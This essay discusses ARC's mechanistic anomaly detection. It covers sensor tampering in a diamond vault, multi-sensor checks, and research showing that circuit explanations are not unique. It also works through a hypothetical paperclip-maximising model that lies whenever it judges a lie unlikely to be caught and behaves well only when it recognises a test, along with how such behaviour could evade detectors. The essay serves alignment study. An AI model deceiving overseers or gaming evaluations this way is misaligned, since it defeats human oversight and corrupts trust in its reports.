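Philosophers have proposed many ways of choosing the type. William Alston suggested using the function the mind actually follows in going from what it perceives to what it believes. We know exactly what function a network computes, but it computes the same one for every input, so this would put all its outputs into one type. We could instead classify inputs by which neurons they activate, but 30 neurons that can each be on or off have more than a billion possible patterns, so almost every input might have a type to itself. Conee and Feldman likewise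 objected that Alston's types were too narrow.

James Beebe proposed a statistical solution in 2004. Roughly, we start with all the processes that solve the same problem by the same procedure, and keep dividing them as long as some further factor affects how often the beliefs are true. Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson replied in 2013 that some factor will always separate the true beliefs from the false ones perfectly, so every type ends up either completely reliable or completely unreliable. With a trusted set, the method instead divides too little. The diamond was really there in every trusted case, so no factor makes any difference, and the whole set counts as one type however many mechanisms are at work. To divide it further, developers would need known examples of tampering, which MAD is supposed to work without.

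Olsson's own solution relies on people's tendency to classify things at the same middle level, saying "dog" rather than "animal" or "poodle". If they also agree about how to classify ways of forming beliefs, the type they agree on is the relevant one. This helps little with a network whose mechanisms people have no names for.

Juan Comesaña's solution carries over best. He classifies a belief by its content and the evidence the person bases it on, and he argues that every theory of justified belief needs some notion of basing anyway. For the vault, the type might be "predicting a diamond on camera on the basis of a represented diamond", which is close to what π is supposed to provide. But people would still have to find out which internal state the prediction depends on and decide whether "a diamond at rest" and "a diamond at rest in lantern light" are one basis or two.

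### Flies or small dark things

A mechanism's history may not fix the right description, because the function it was selected for can also be described more or less specifically. Cells in a frog's visual system respond to passing flies and make the frog snap at them. They also respond to pellets from an air gun. Responding to a pellet is a mistake if the cells' function is to detect flies, but not if it is to detect small, dark, moving things.

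Where frogs evolved, nearly all the small, dark, moving things were flies. Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection therefore can't determine whether frogs snap at flies or at small, dark, moving things, since their ancestors would have caught the same meals either way. PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content* describes this indeterminacy as the main objection to theories that use biological functions to explain what mental states represent. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* says that scientists might disagree about whether a neuron represents prey, a flying insect, a small target or a black dot, but usually assume that only one answer is right.

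Neander replied by choosing the most specific description of what a part itself contributes. In her example, a change in an antelope's haemoglobin lets its blood take up more oxygen, which lets the antelope live on higher ground, which helps it survive. All of these effects explain why selection favoured the change, but the haemoglobin's own function is to take up oxygen. If the antelope stays in the valley because of a sore hoof, its haemoglobin hasn't malfunctioned. By the same reasoning, the frog's cells are for detecting small, dark, moving things.

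We could apply this rule to a network, but it would tend to give the wrong answer for the vault. The most specific job of a mechanism that keeps an object steady from frame to frame might be to carry a patch of colour forward. It does that job just as well for a fake diamond as for a real one.

Millikan looks instead at the system that uses the signal. The frog's digestion benefits from the snap only if the frog catches food, so on her view the signal is about food. If the vault's owner is the user of the camera predictions, the predictions serve her only if the diamond is there. This is the right standard, but it comes from the owner's needs, which a detector can't find by examining the network.

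Fred Dretske discussed bacteria that contain tiny magnets and live in water without oxygen. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets guide them down, away from the oxygen near the surface. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby and the bacteria swim up and die, we can say that they misjudged where the oxygen was, or that they correctly followed the local magnetic field. Dretske thought there was a better case for saying that an animal detects a danger itself if it can recognise the danger in several ways, because the danger is what the different cues have in common. Someone could still say that the animal detects "one cue or another", so he also required it to be able to learn new cues. ARC has a similar idea for the vault, using several sensors in place of several cues.

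Developers can give a network almost any input they like, which is an advantage over biologists who study frogs. If two descriptions match on the trusted set, developers can try to build an input on which the two differ. They would still have to recognise which result was the good one.

### Three routes to a safe-looking diamond

ARC illustrates the problem with a diagram of causes. The diamond may appear safe because nobody tries to steal it, because someone tries and a clever defence stops them, or because someone tampers with the sensors. Suppose nobody tried to steal the diamond in any of the trusted cases, and the only sensor is a camera.

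| Why the diamond appears safe | What keeps the diamond in place | What makes the camera show it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | Familiar | Familiar |
| A clever defence stops a robber | New | Familiar |
| Someone tampers with the camera | Nothing | New |

A detector flags tampering because π can leave out the link from tampering to the camera and still explain the trusted cases. But π can also leave out the link from the defence to the diamond's safety. A chain of causes explains its result only if every link is included, so π would leave the picture unexplained and the detector would flag the defence as well.

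If we made the detector less strict by passing any output with at least one familiar link, the result could depend on how we divide the process into links. Suppose the robber tampers by holding a photograph in front of the lens. If we describe this as one new link, from the photograph to the footage, the detector would pass the defence but not the tampering. But we can also describe it as two links, from the photograph to the light that enters the lens, and from the light to the footage. The second link is familiar, so the tampering would pass too.

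Filan gave a more extravagant version of the defence, in which an AI system has always protected the diamond by building walls, until the devil appears and says it can keep the diamond only by beating him at chess. Xu agreed that this was probably a different mechanism. He wanted the diamond to appear on camera "for the normal reason", but it could actually be there "for any reason".

One way to achieve this might be to check only part of the system. Xu imagined one network that chooses actions, another that predicts what the cameras will show, and a third that looks for a diamond in the predicted footage. If the check covers only the second and third networks, unusual reasoning about chess in the first doesn't matter. However, the predictor still has to infer that winning the game will keep the diamond in place, and that inference could be new. Xu didn't find the idea particularly plausible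 either, partly because nobody would know whether the predictor had learned as much as the network that chose the actions.

Christiano's answer about the cancer drug relied on the same distinction. In the comments on ARC's post, Vaniver had already suggested that there might be something like a normal reason for a patient to count as healthy. Vaniver was less hopeful about designs for a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure that surrounds a star to collect its energy. Developers can collect trusted cases of healthy patients but not of working Dyson spheres, since nobody has seen one.

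Matolcsi (2025) described a more exotic robbery, in which the robber sends a swarm of nanobots to take the diamond. The AI system builds its own swarm to shoot down the robber's, and the diamond drops back into place before it has left the vault. Matolcsi doubted that any definition would count this defense as the usual reason for a diamond to stay put while still counting tampering as unusual.

According to him, others at ARC agreed that a check based only on examples would probably flag the nanobots by mistake. They expected such mistakes only in outlandish cases, whereas he thought a false alarm might occur whenever a robber brought a slightly different drill. He wasn't sure the disagreement was meaningful, because nobody had an algorithm that would settle what the detector did.

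ARC had some reasons to continue despite this problem. A system barred from protecting the diamond in unfamiliar ways could still act in ways no human could understand, as long as the link from the diamond to the camera stayed the same. If the aim is to catch a model that suddenly turns against its developers, it may be acceptable to flag every unfamiliar situation for people to review. Flagging isn't enough for eliciting latent knowledge, where the method has to work in unfamiliar situations.

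### Adding a second sensor

ARC's proposed remedy is a pressure plate under the diamond. This places the boundary at the diamond's safety, the latest common cause of the two readings. Earlier events, such as a clever defence, should make no difference.

Suppose there is a diamond in half the trusted cases, so each sensor reports one half the time. If the sensors were unrelated, both would report a diamond in 25% of cases. In fact both do so in 50%, and π has to explain the difference. The detector looks for a sub-explanation that meets two conditions:

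1. On the trusted set, it explains at least 1 − ε of the cases in which both readings are good.
2. On the new input, it explains why the camera's reading is good and also, separately, why the plate's reading is good.

Among the sub-explanations that meet both conditions, the detector picks the one that explains the least about why the two readings are good together on the new input. If that sub-explanation doesn't explain why they are good together, the detector flags the output.

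A heuristic argument presumes that two things are unrelated until someone adds a reason to connect them. It can therefore explain each sensor's reading without explaining both, which Xu admitted sounds absurd. If stray noise makes each sensor wrong once in 1,000 cases, both will be wrong together about once in a million. An explanation that assumes the sensors are never both wrong loses almost nothing on the trusted set. But when someone has interfered with both sensors, the same assumption leaves their agreement completely unexplained.

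On a quiet night, the sub-explanation must include the diamond's safety to account for either reading. The first condition also requires it to include the link from variation in the diamond's safety to the covariance between the sensors, because almost all the agreement in the trusted set comes from that link. The sub-explanation therefore explains the two readings together, and the output passes.

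When a clever defence stops a robber, only the defence explains the camera and plate readings, so the sub-explanation must include the defence to meet the second condition. The rest of the argument is the same as on a quiet night. The diamond is safe, and the link that the trusted set requires explains why both sensors agree. This output passes too, although no trusted case involved a defence.

When someone tampers with both sensors, the second condition requires links from the tampering to the camera and to the plate. But nothing requires a link from the tampering to the agreement between the sensors, because tampering accounts for at most a tiny fraction of that agreement in the trusted set. The detector leaves that link out and flags the output.

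Xu illustrated the purpose of the two-sensor test with five levers that each cost $1 to pull. Pulling the first three builds a wall that stops the robber. The fourth turns on one sensor, and the fifth turns on the other. A search for the cheapest way to make both sensors report a diamond would choose the last two levers, for $2 instead of $3. The test would reject this plan and accept the wall.

Filan objected that tampering can have a common cause as well. If a capable AI system wants both sensors to report a diamond, that one fact seems to explain both readings. Xu agreed that this was compelling and found the matter confusing. He answered that the mechanisms have to be more detailed, because wanting a result doesn't ensure it and the system still has to manipulate each sensor. So the test works only if we describe tampering as two acts rather than as a single plan, and Xu had no general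 rule for choosing the more detailed description.

The proposal also requires π to include the diamond's safety as a separate step. If π instead linked "nobody tries to steal the diamond" directly to the sensors' agreement, it would explain a trusted set without robberies equally well, but it wouldn't explain why the sensors agree after a clever defence.

A good fake is a further problem for the two-sensor test. If a robber leaves an object that looks and weighs the same as the diamond, the latest common cause of both readings is the object now on the plate. The test is designed to ignore how the diamond got there, so it seems to lose the part of π that excluded the perfect replica. ARC points out that the real world has far more relationships than the one between these two sensors, and a third sensor might expose the fake, but only if it responded to something the robber hadn't copied.

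Filan also worried about improvements. Suppose two people watch the camera feeds, and an AI system keeps them healthy and alert. Their reports might then agree more often than before, for a new reason, and Xu wasn't sure whether the check would flag this. He suggested making changes slowly and collecting a new trusted set after each one. If someone added a sixth camera to a vault with five, the system would not use the new camera until there were trusted cases with all six.

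### When tampering is only half done

Matolcsi described another proposal from ARC, which uses the fact that partial tampering tends to give an incoherent picture. Suppose a predictor takes a list of proposed actions and predicts the footage, and we ask what would happen if the AI system carried out only some of them. If the system defends the diamond honestly and we remove the action that locks the door, the robber may get in, and then every camera will show an empty vault, which is a bad result but a coherent one. If the system tampers with two cameras and we remove one of those actions, one camera will show a diamond and the other won't.

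Xu's levers behave the same way. If we leave out one of the three levers that build the wall, the robber takes the diamond and neither sensor reports it. If we leave out one of the two levers that control the sensors, the sensors contradict each other. The proposal doesn't require the defence to resemble anything in the trusted set, so in principle it could accept the nanobots.

Matolcsi thought this idea was clever and might sometimes be useful, but he had doubts. A plan with 30 actions has more than a billion subsets, although he expected an efficient search could handle them. The weak connection to heuristic arguments troubled him more. If the actions were written in English, anyone could delete half the sentences without a theory of explanation. Even if they were in a code people couldn't read, developers could still try rough deletions, or add noise to the model's activations and look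 for contradictions. He supported such experiments but didn't see what π would add to them.

An AI system could also hire people to tamper with the cameras, or build another AI system to do it. If we delete half of these actions, the helpers may do the whole job or none of it, and the picture will be coherent either way. ARC's answer seemed to be that instead of actions, we should delete parts of the explanation, such as "the hired people will tamper with the second camera". Matolcsi never understood how this would work. For example, an honest defence depends on gravity staying constant, and he had no idea whether deleting that fact from the explanation would make the predicted picture incoherent.

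The proposal can also flag an honest system. Suppose the robber wants to take the diamond and tamper with the cameras, and the AI system protects both. If we delete half its actions, it may protect only half the cameras. The robber tampers with the others, and the footage becomes incoherent even though the AI system did nothing wrong. According to Matolcsi, ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution. He also warned that he might have misunderstood the proposal, and that there might be a better version based on deleting parts of an explanation.

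### Is there only one explanation?

All these proposals assume that the trusted cases have a single explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the usual standards of mechanistic interpretability identify only one explanation, using networks small enough for a computer to check every candidate.

Their main example computes XOR, which takes two inputs and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. One way to do this is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether the first is 1 without the second, or the second without the first. Both methods give the right answer for all four possible inputs, but their intermediate steps differ.

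The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, and looked for explanations in two ways. First, they removed neurons and connections and ran what was left. This produced 85 different circuits, or parts of the network, that computed XOR perfectly. They looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logical steps such as "and" and "or", and found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit.

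They also searched in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for places in the network that might carry out its steps. To test a match, they replaced the activity at one such place with the activity from a different input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They tried two algorithms and found perfect matches for both, 159 in all. Together, the searches in both directions produced 45,702 explanations, most of which were incompatible with each other.

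As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the researchers searched only some of the possible circuits. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, but adding tasks beyond about four didn't reduce it further. Choosing the simplest interpretation didn't leave only one either.

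If this also holds for π, two explanations might both account for every trusted case while only one accounts for the new output. A detector would then pass or flag that output depending on which explanation it happened to find.

Before Méloux and colleagues published their results, Christiano told Kumar that the detector could perhaps avoid this by considering every explanation, not just the sub-explanations of π, if this could be done without causing false alarms. It would flag an output if any explanation of the trusted cases failed to cover it. That removes the element of luck, but using many explanations makes false alarms more likely. Suppose there are 1,000 explanations, and each has a 0.1% chance of failing on a harmless output. If these chances were independent, at least one explanation would fail 63% of the time. Real explanations of one network would overlap, so the rate would probably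 be lower, but nobody knows by how much.

The problem for ARC may be smaller than Méloux and colleagues' results suggest. A circuit leaves out most of the network, whereas π is supposed to estimate what the whole network does, so several circuits could be overlapping parts of one π. Later work on language models gives this view some support.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied how five language models copy a sequence. Given "A B C D … A B C", for example, a model should continue with D. The researchers used common words in some tests and rare words in others, and extracted 75 circuits with an automatic method. The circuits for common and rare words looked different, but so did circuits from repeated runs on words of similar frequency. A circuit's distinctive connections also helped with words of other frequencies. In all but the smallest model, a core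 of connections shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of their performance. They concluded that the method was picking different samples from a set of interchangeable circuits.

They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small models to copy from the text after one cue and to answer from memory after another. After confirming that the two tasks relied on different components, they ran the tests, which showed that the circuits differed in what they did as well as in structure. So it may be possible to group circuits by what they do and ignore harmless differences in their connections. A circuit's measured accuracy also depended on which connections the researchers kept. It could be up to 85 percentage points higher when they kept every outgoing connection of the circuit's components than when they kept only the connections the method had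 selected.

The problem extends beyond toy networks. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can account for the same behaviour. The number of possible circuits grows so quickly with the size of a network that many of them must add up to nearly the same result, and a small difference doesn't change the answer if the model scores that answer far above the others.

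Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested three small language models on two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Copying the activity of 12 neurons from a question about the country could change the answer from "Paris" to "France". Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12. In 17 of the 28 questions where the whole group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. This happened more often when the model was less sure of its answer, but Yavuz chose the boundary between sure and unsure after seeing some of the results.

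Another of Yavuz's experiments shows that the explanation depends on what we want explained. Setting 12 neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the correct capital by 27%. Replacing their values with values from questions about other countries had almost no effect, because the neurons were about equally active for every question. They help explain why the model answers well at all, but not why it answers "Paris" rather than "Stockholm". ARC's π explains variation across the trusted set, so it would largely omit such neurons, even though the model relies on them every time.

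*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) accepts Méloux and colleagues' point that matching an algorithm's steps to a network doesn't by itself make an interpretation valid. It also argues that the usual test makes partial explanations hard to judge because it allows only a match or no match, and it suggests measuring the distance between computations instead. A detector could use such a measure, but someone would have to decide how small the distance must be for two outputs to have the same reason.

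Méloux and colleagues consider whether it matters if a network has many explanations. In physics, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is convenient. An engineer could likewise use whichever explanation of a network is convenient, as long as they all predict its behaviour equally well. This is harder to do in MAD, because two explanations that give the same results on every trusted case can still differ on whether a new output is normal.

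## Does a model that deceived all along defect for its usual reason?

In the vault examples, the danger usually comes from a robber. ARC hopes that MAD could also help when the danger comes from the model itself. In its example, developers train a network to predict videos and happen to get a model whose goal is to maximize the number of paperclips. During training, the model predicts the videos accurately because it concludes that it must do so to survive. After deployment, it starts giving false answers because it concludes that they would help a robot rebellion, which would lead to more paperclips.

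In this example of deceptive alignment, the trusted cases contain no tampering, and the model's predictions in them were all accurate. But the model's goal has been to make paperclips all along, so it might make its first deceptive prediction for the same reason it made all the accurate ones.

### What varies and what stays fixed

ARC expects the accurate predictions and the lies to involve the same parts of the model but different mechanisms, because the outputs vary for different reasons. During training, the model's answers vary from video to video because its beliefs about what will happen vary. It decides to answer honestly every time, so that decision explains none of the variation. After deployment, the answers vary with what would help the rebellion, and perhaps also with whether the model decides to be honest on a given occasion.

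Xu defended a similar argument when Filan described an AI system that plans every day to behave well until day 50 and then take over. Suppose training covers the first 40 days and people keep using the system until day 60. Any explanation of why the system never harmed anyone in training has to include that it checks the date and that the date was always before day 50. On day 50 that is no longer true, so the explanation doesn't apply. A detector could flag this change before the system had done anything, without predicting what it was about to do.

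Matolcsi expected that a narrow definition of the usual reason would cause many false alarms in unfamiliar situations. Under a broad definition, a model that turns on its developers is acting for its usual reason, since it has always done whatever was most useful at the time for gaining power. He accepted that a definition in between might work, but he never understood why ARC believed that such a definition had to exist.

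Both sides can describe the same events correctly. Suppose a cashier never steals from the till because a security camera points at it. One day the camera breaks, and he takes the money. He wanted the money all along and weighed the risk the same way every day. But the explanation of why the till was never short includes a working camera, and that day the camera was broken.

### One decision rule, three descriptions

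Suppose a model answers one question about each video: will the next frame show a diamond? It answers 1 for yes and 0 for no, using this rule:

1. Work out b, the answer it believes is true.
2. Work out s, the answer that would help the rebellion most.
3. Estimate c, the probability that people would catch a false answer.
4. Expect 100 paperclips from giving the true answer. If s is false, expect 1,000 × (1 − c) paperclips from giving it.
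5. Give the answer with the higher expected number of paperclips.

A lie is worth more than the truth when 1,000 × (1 − c) > 100, or c < 0.9. During training, people check the answers carefully, and c is 0.99. After deployment, they check less, and c falls to 0.5.

| Case | b | s | c | Value of the truth | Value of the lie | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, diamond in view | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
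| Training, empty vault | 0 | 1 | 0.99 | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Deployment, empty vault | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 100 | 500 | 1 |

The last output is a lie. Whether the model told it for the usual reason depends on how we describe what the model did in training. The next table also includes a harmless new case in which c is 0.95, so the lie is worth only 50 paperclips and the model tells the truth.

| Description of the training cases | The lie, c = 0.5 | The honest answer, c = 0.95 |
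|---|---|---|
| It gives the answer that promises the most paperclips. | passes | passes |
| It gives the answer it believes, because c is at least 0.9. | flagged | passes |
| It gives the answer it believes, because c is 0.99. | flagged | flagged |

All three descriptions fit every training case. Matolcsi's objection uses the first, and ARC's argument depends on something like the second. The third is too detailed to be useful, because a detector using it would flag honest answers whenever c changed slightly.

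However, the first description doesn't explain why the answers were accurate, which is what the developers want to know. A model that always gave the answer that led to the most paperclips could lie all the time. Its goal explains its accurate answers only if we add that people would probably have caught a lie. That gives us the second description, which the lie doesn't fit, even though the motive is the same.

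ARC's focus on variation gives the same answer. If half the trusted cases show a diamond, the average output is 0.5. When the model lies, it outputs 1, which is 0.5 above average. The model's belief accounted for all the variation in the trusted cases, but here the belief alone would have produced an output of 0, which is 0.5 below average. The difference between 0 and 1 comes from s, which never affected an output in the trusted set.

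So for this rule ARC has the better argument, as long as a detector can find b, s and c, which nobody has labelled in a real network.

The argument also applies to changes that don't matter. Xu suggested that a detector might always flag a quantity that had one value throughout training and has a different value now. He admitted that this could flag too much, since a system trained before 2024 would never have seen 2024 as the date. Filan mentioned Bing's Sydney chatbot, whose users insisted that the year was 2023, although no user had done so during training. Suppose an honest model uses the year to predict what kind of number plates passing cars will have. The year is constant in training and new in deployment, just as c is for the paperclip model. The form of the two explanations doesn't show that one change is dangerous and the other isn't.

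### When motive and mechanism come apart

The paperclip model has a bad motive throughout, but ARC also describes a model whose motive stays innocent. This model aims only to predict the world accurately, but it thinks that it may be in a simulation and that someone probably built the simulation to influence predictors like itself. Its predictions are reasonable in ordinary conditions. At key moments, it concludes that the simulators are fairly likely to introduce errors and use the influence they have gained, so it predicts those errors.

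The model's objective is still accuracy when it makes these strange predictions, but they could be as dangerous as deliberate lies. ARC expects MAD to flag them for the same reason it would flag the paperclip model. A test that looked only for a change of motive would flag neither model.

Xu also gave an example in which the new plan could be good or bad. A meteor is about to hit the Earth, and an AI system has to do something unprecedented to deflect it. Another sees the meteor and decides that people will be too distracted to stop a rebellion. Both plans are new, but if the first system has always wanted to protect people and the second has always wanted power, neither system has a new motive. A test based on motives would pass both plans, while a strict test based on mechanisms might flag both.

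For the vault, Xu proposed checking why the diamond appears on camera and ignoring how the system kept it safe. This is harder with a deceptive model, because people also need to check its decision to be honest, and ignoring its planning may mean ignoring that decision too.

If a detector flags the first lie, ARC suggests shutting the system down and retraining it on that case. This wouldn't be enough if a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe, or if people couldn't work out the right answer even after the flag.

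Retraining might stop the paperclip model from wanting paperclips, or it might only teach the model that c was higher than it had thought. In the second case, the model would tell the truth in similar situations but still lie when it was confident it wouldn't be caught. Christiano wrote in 2026 that training against bad behaviour could produce models that still seek reward but try harder to avoid penalties. He thought evidence from the last few years had made this look more likely.

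### Goals as steps in an explanation

"The model wants paperclips and is good at getting them" explains the model's behavior by its goal, without saying how it achieves that goal. Matolcsi called such explanations teleological. ARC had used the same word for explaining a network by its training, but Matolcsi was concerned with steps in π that mention an agent's purpose.

He thought such steps were unavoidable because he saw no other way to explain events concisely in a world full of agents. For example, he expects to find food in a shop in the morning because the employees are fairly competent and it is their job to stock the shelves. He doesn't know where they buy the food or how they transport it. If an AI system protects a vault with the help of guards, locksmiths and other software, π will presumably include steps of this kind.

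But suppose the whole explanation is that the cameras show a diamond because a competent AI system has the goal of making them show one. This is true whether the system locks the door or puts a photograph in front of the lens, so an explanation that contains this step would pass both.

The step doesn't specify how the goal is achieved. This matters little for the shop, because almost any way of getting food onto the shelves would satisfy the customer, but some ways of making the vault's cameras show a diamond involve losing the diamond. Changing the goal in the explanation to "keep the diamond in the vault" would exclude tampering. But in the trusted cases, the diamond was always both in the vault and on camera, so the system's success fits this goal and the goal of showing a diamond on camera equally well.

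Delegation makes the problem worse. If the system hires people or builds another AI system to look after the vault, an explanation could rely on the helpers being competent and doing what they were asked. Matolcsi considered this very dangerous because the helpers might be tampering with the cameras.

ARC's general answer was that an explanation only has to include as much as the model knows. If the model has planned the tampering in detail, the explanation π must include those details. Matolcsi never understood how to make this precise. ARC wanted to explain why the cameras actually show a diamond, not why the model believes they will, so he didn't see how the model's knowledge could limit what the explanation has to include. A model might also hire competent people without knowing how they will do the job, and an explanation limited to the model's knowledge would then contain only their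 goal.

### What an explanation may take for granted

Purposive steps are part of the wider problem of deciding when an explanation can stop. In another of Matolcsi's examples, the language model GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama". The full explanation would include the 2008 presidential election and everything that led to it, but nobody expects to find that in the network. We have to accept as a basic fact that "Obama" usually follows "Barack" in the training text.

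But if people can accept facts like this, they might also accept that the model behaves well whenever they ask it to, and they would then have learned nothing about whether it is deceptive. Matolcsi wanted the fact about good behavior to break down further, for example into "the model wants power" and "pretending to be nice during tests helps it get power". He knew of no method that would reliably do this without also breaking down "Barack Obama".

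A method that explained too much would also fail. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but doesn't know that gravity explains both. A search that rewards deeper explanations might use up its computing power rediscovering Newton's theory before it reached anything related to deception.

One commenter replied that ordinary training already makes choices like these. Nobody tells a network whether to memorise that apples fall and pears fall or to learn a general rule. Training settles this by reducing the error. A search for explanations might work similarly, and it wouldn't treat deception as basic, since a deceptive model works out its deception from other things. Matolcsi answered that the search must also reliably explain scheming even when this does nothing to improve the model's performance, and he didn't see what would make it do so.

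In 2026, a researcher who had recently returned to ARC wrote under Matolcsi's first article that in 2025 ARC had expected to treat some logical facts as unexplained, such as a chess queen being worth nine pawns. This was worrying because "the model tells the truth" might then go unexplained too. ARC no longer accepted such exceptions. If a system consists only of computation, an explanation has to account for all of its learned structure. For example, it should be possible to calculate how much losing its queen lowers a chess model's chance of winning, and the result should be more accurate than an estimate from playing many games.

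ARC still accepts basic facts without explanation when they concern data from the outside world, but prefers them to be as simple as possible. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple and takes up only a tiny part of the model. "This model always behaves well when we ask it to" is about as complicated as the model itself, because stating it in full would require specifying the model. ARC therefore doesn't need a sharp boundary between what it explains and what it accepts. A search that prefers simple facts should take the regularities in the data as given and derive the model's good behaviour from them.

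This would rule out the most dangerous purposive step. "The model is competent and wants the cameras to show a diamond" is a claim about the network's computation, so π would have to derive the model's success from its weights. By contrast, ARC plans to learn facts about outside tools and people from data, such as the fact that a calculator usually gives the right result. The researcher agreed with Matolcsi that if an AI system builds another one to do its job, people will be uncertain whether the new system is aligned. The first system will be uncertain too, and ARC doesn't promise to solve that problem for it.

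In the reply, the researcher conceded that the data could come from a process that draws cases at random and discards any in which the model misbehaves. The selection would then explain the model's good behaviour in the data. The researcher thought no learning system would adopt such a complicated hypothesis, but developers do something very similar when they assemble a trusted set by discarding the model's bad outputs. They would do better to choose the situations first and then look at what the model did in them.

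ARC hasn't tested this part of the plan. The researcher said that it wasn't the main focus and that ARC could test it fairly quickly once it could explain networks in purely computational settings. Matolcsi thanked the researcher for the update but said he was no longer close enough to the subject to respond in detail. In ARC's 2026 overview, Winer wrote that Matolcsi's articles leave out much of what is now central to ARC's work.

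### When the trusted cases were only tests

Xu told Filan that he wanted to assume a clean set of cases in which the AI system never does anything bad. With enough cases, this limits how often the system can misbehave at random. If it misbehaved once in 100,000 cases, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in a million cases would be about 1 in 22,000. A detector could then treat the first misbehaviour as something new. This reasoning holds only if the later cases come from the same source as the trusted ones, and if people can recognise misbehaviour when they see it.

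Matolcsi doubted that anyone could collect a set of trusted cases that was both varied enough and clean enough. A deceptive model might already have committed small, unnoticed acts of sabotage during training. If they make up more than ε of the trusted cases, every plausibly good explanation must include them, and a larger act of sabotage that works the same way would not be flagged.

A trusted set can also be contaminated without containing a single bad output. Suppose the paperclip model's estimate of c depends on r, the probability that it is being tested. It expects people to catch every lie during a test and half of its lies otherwise:

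c = r + 0.5 × (1 − r)

The model tells the truth when c is at least 0.9, so r is at least 0.8. In every trusted case, the model is at least 80% sure that it is being tested, and it answers correctly. People are right to believe each answer. But the answers are correct because the model recognises a test, and collecting more answers won't reveal this. A better choice of ε won't reveal it either, since there are no bad cases to leave out.

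A precise detector could still work. Suppose r falls to 0.3 after deployment. Then c is 0.65, a lie is worth 350 paperclips, and the model lies. If π includes the fact that r was always at least 0.8, π doesn't cover this output, and the detector flags it. So a contaminated trusted set doesn't have to defeat MAD, as long as π contains the model's recognition of the test as a separate step.

The developers' response to false alarms may be more of a problem. Once the model detects that it is no longer being tested, the detector could flag nearly everything it does, including its true answers. Some true answers also help the rebellion, so b and s are the same. The developers check a few hundred of these, find that they are correct, and add them to the trusted set to stop the false alarms. The set now includes answers that the model gave because they helped the rebellion. If these are common enough,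 π has to cover the mechanism that produced them, and it will also cover later lies. Xu suggested collecting new trusted cases after each change in the vault, but with a deceptive model this could add the mechanism that people want to exclude.

Current models seem to recognise tests. In his 2026 post about returning to ARC, Christiano wrote that AI systems were already fully aware that people were evaluating them. He thought today's systems were mostly concerned with their immediate task and would take over only if this helped them complete it. He was more worried about a system whose goal was to be deployed as widely as possible, which would do whatever it took to look aligned in every evaluation. If training happened to push a capable model towards this kind of goal, its behaviour would appear to improve, and further training would reinforce the change.

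In the same post, Christiano mentioned a model that tries to hack into the AI company Hugging Face to get reward. He thought that going from such a model to one that would try to take over the US government required no conceptually surprising change, only a smarter model behaving similarly on a larger scale.

A model that seeks reward in this way could contaminate a trusted set even if it had no long-term goal. If developers take their trusted cases from evaluations, they may be collecting behaviour aimed at the scorer. An output can score well and look normal even though the model produced it for a reason that won't apply when there is no scorer.

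ARC's newer plans include a way to look for defection without deciding whether the model's reason has changed. In a 2026 discussion, an ARC researcher said that a good explanation of a chess model would never show that the model wasn't trying, but an estimate of its chance of winning a particular game would be lower when it wasn't. Similarly, people could estimate how likely an investigation of an AI system's actions would be to find something that looked horribly wrong. This estimate should rise sharply when the system starts trying to take over. It wouldn't rise if the system could take over in a way that no investigation would reveal, and the researcher thought people would still need a way to refer to the causes of what they observe in that case.

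## Can different mechanisms always be told apart?

Every detector described so far has to separate outputs produced by different mechanisms. This may sometimes be impossible in practice, even if the mechanisms are plainly different and the detector can read every weight in the network. In ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, Christiano looked for a case where separating them might fail, and the best one he found comes from number theory.

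### Two ways to pass the Fermat test

The Fermat primality test is a quick way to check whether a whole number n is likely to be prime. We choose a random whole number a smaller than n, called the base, and find the remainder when we divide aⁿ by n. If the remainder is a, n passes. For example, 7 passes with base 2, because 2⁷ = 128 = 18 × 7 + 2. But 9 fails, because 2⁹ = 512 = 56 × 9 + 8. Primes pass with every base. Composite numbers, which have smaller factors other than 1, sometimes pass, but those that do usually fail with a second base.

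The exceptions are the Carmichael numbers, which are composite but pass with every base. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. To see why it passes, we can look at its three prime factors separately. If a prime p doesn't divide a, then a^(p−1) leaves remainder 1 when we divide it by p. For 3, 11 and 17, the exponents p − 1 are 2, 10 and 16, and all of these divide 560:

560 = 2 × 280 = 10 × 56 = 16 × 35

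So a^560 also leaves remainder 1 for each of the three primes, and a^561 leaves the same remainder as a. If one of the primes does divide a, then a^561 and a both leave remainder 0 for that prime. Either way, a^561 − a is a multiple of 3, 11 and 17, and therefore of 561.

A number n passes with every base if p − 1 divides n − 1 for each of its prime factors p, and no prime factor occurs twice. (ARC leaves out the second condition, but it is needed, because 9 = 3 × 3 fails even though 3 − 1 divides 9 − 1.) A prime meets these conditions trivially, because its only prime factor is itself. A Carmichael number meets them through a coincidence among its factors.

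There are 78,498 primes below one million and only 43 Carmichael numbers. Someone who noticed that certain numbers always pass, and came up with the concept of a prime to explain this, could easily study a thousand examples without finding an exception. Suppose they then use an AI system to find a number that passes and has some other property. If that property is rare among primes but common among composite numbers, the search may return a Carmichael number. In an extreme case, they might ask for a multiple of 17 that is greater than 17. No prime meets that condition, and the smallest number that meets it and always passes is 561.

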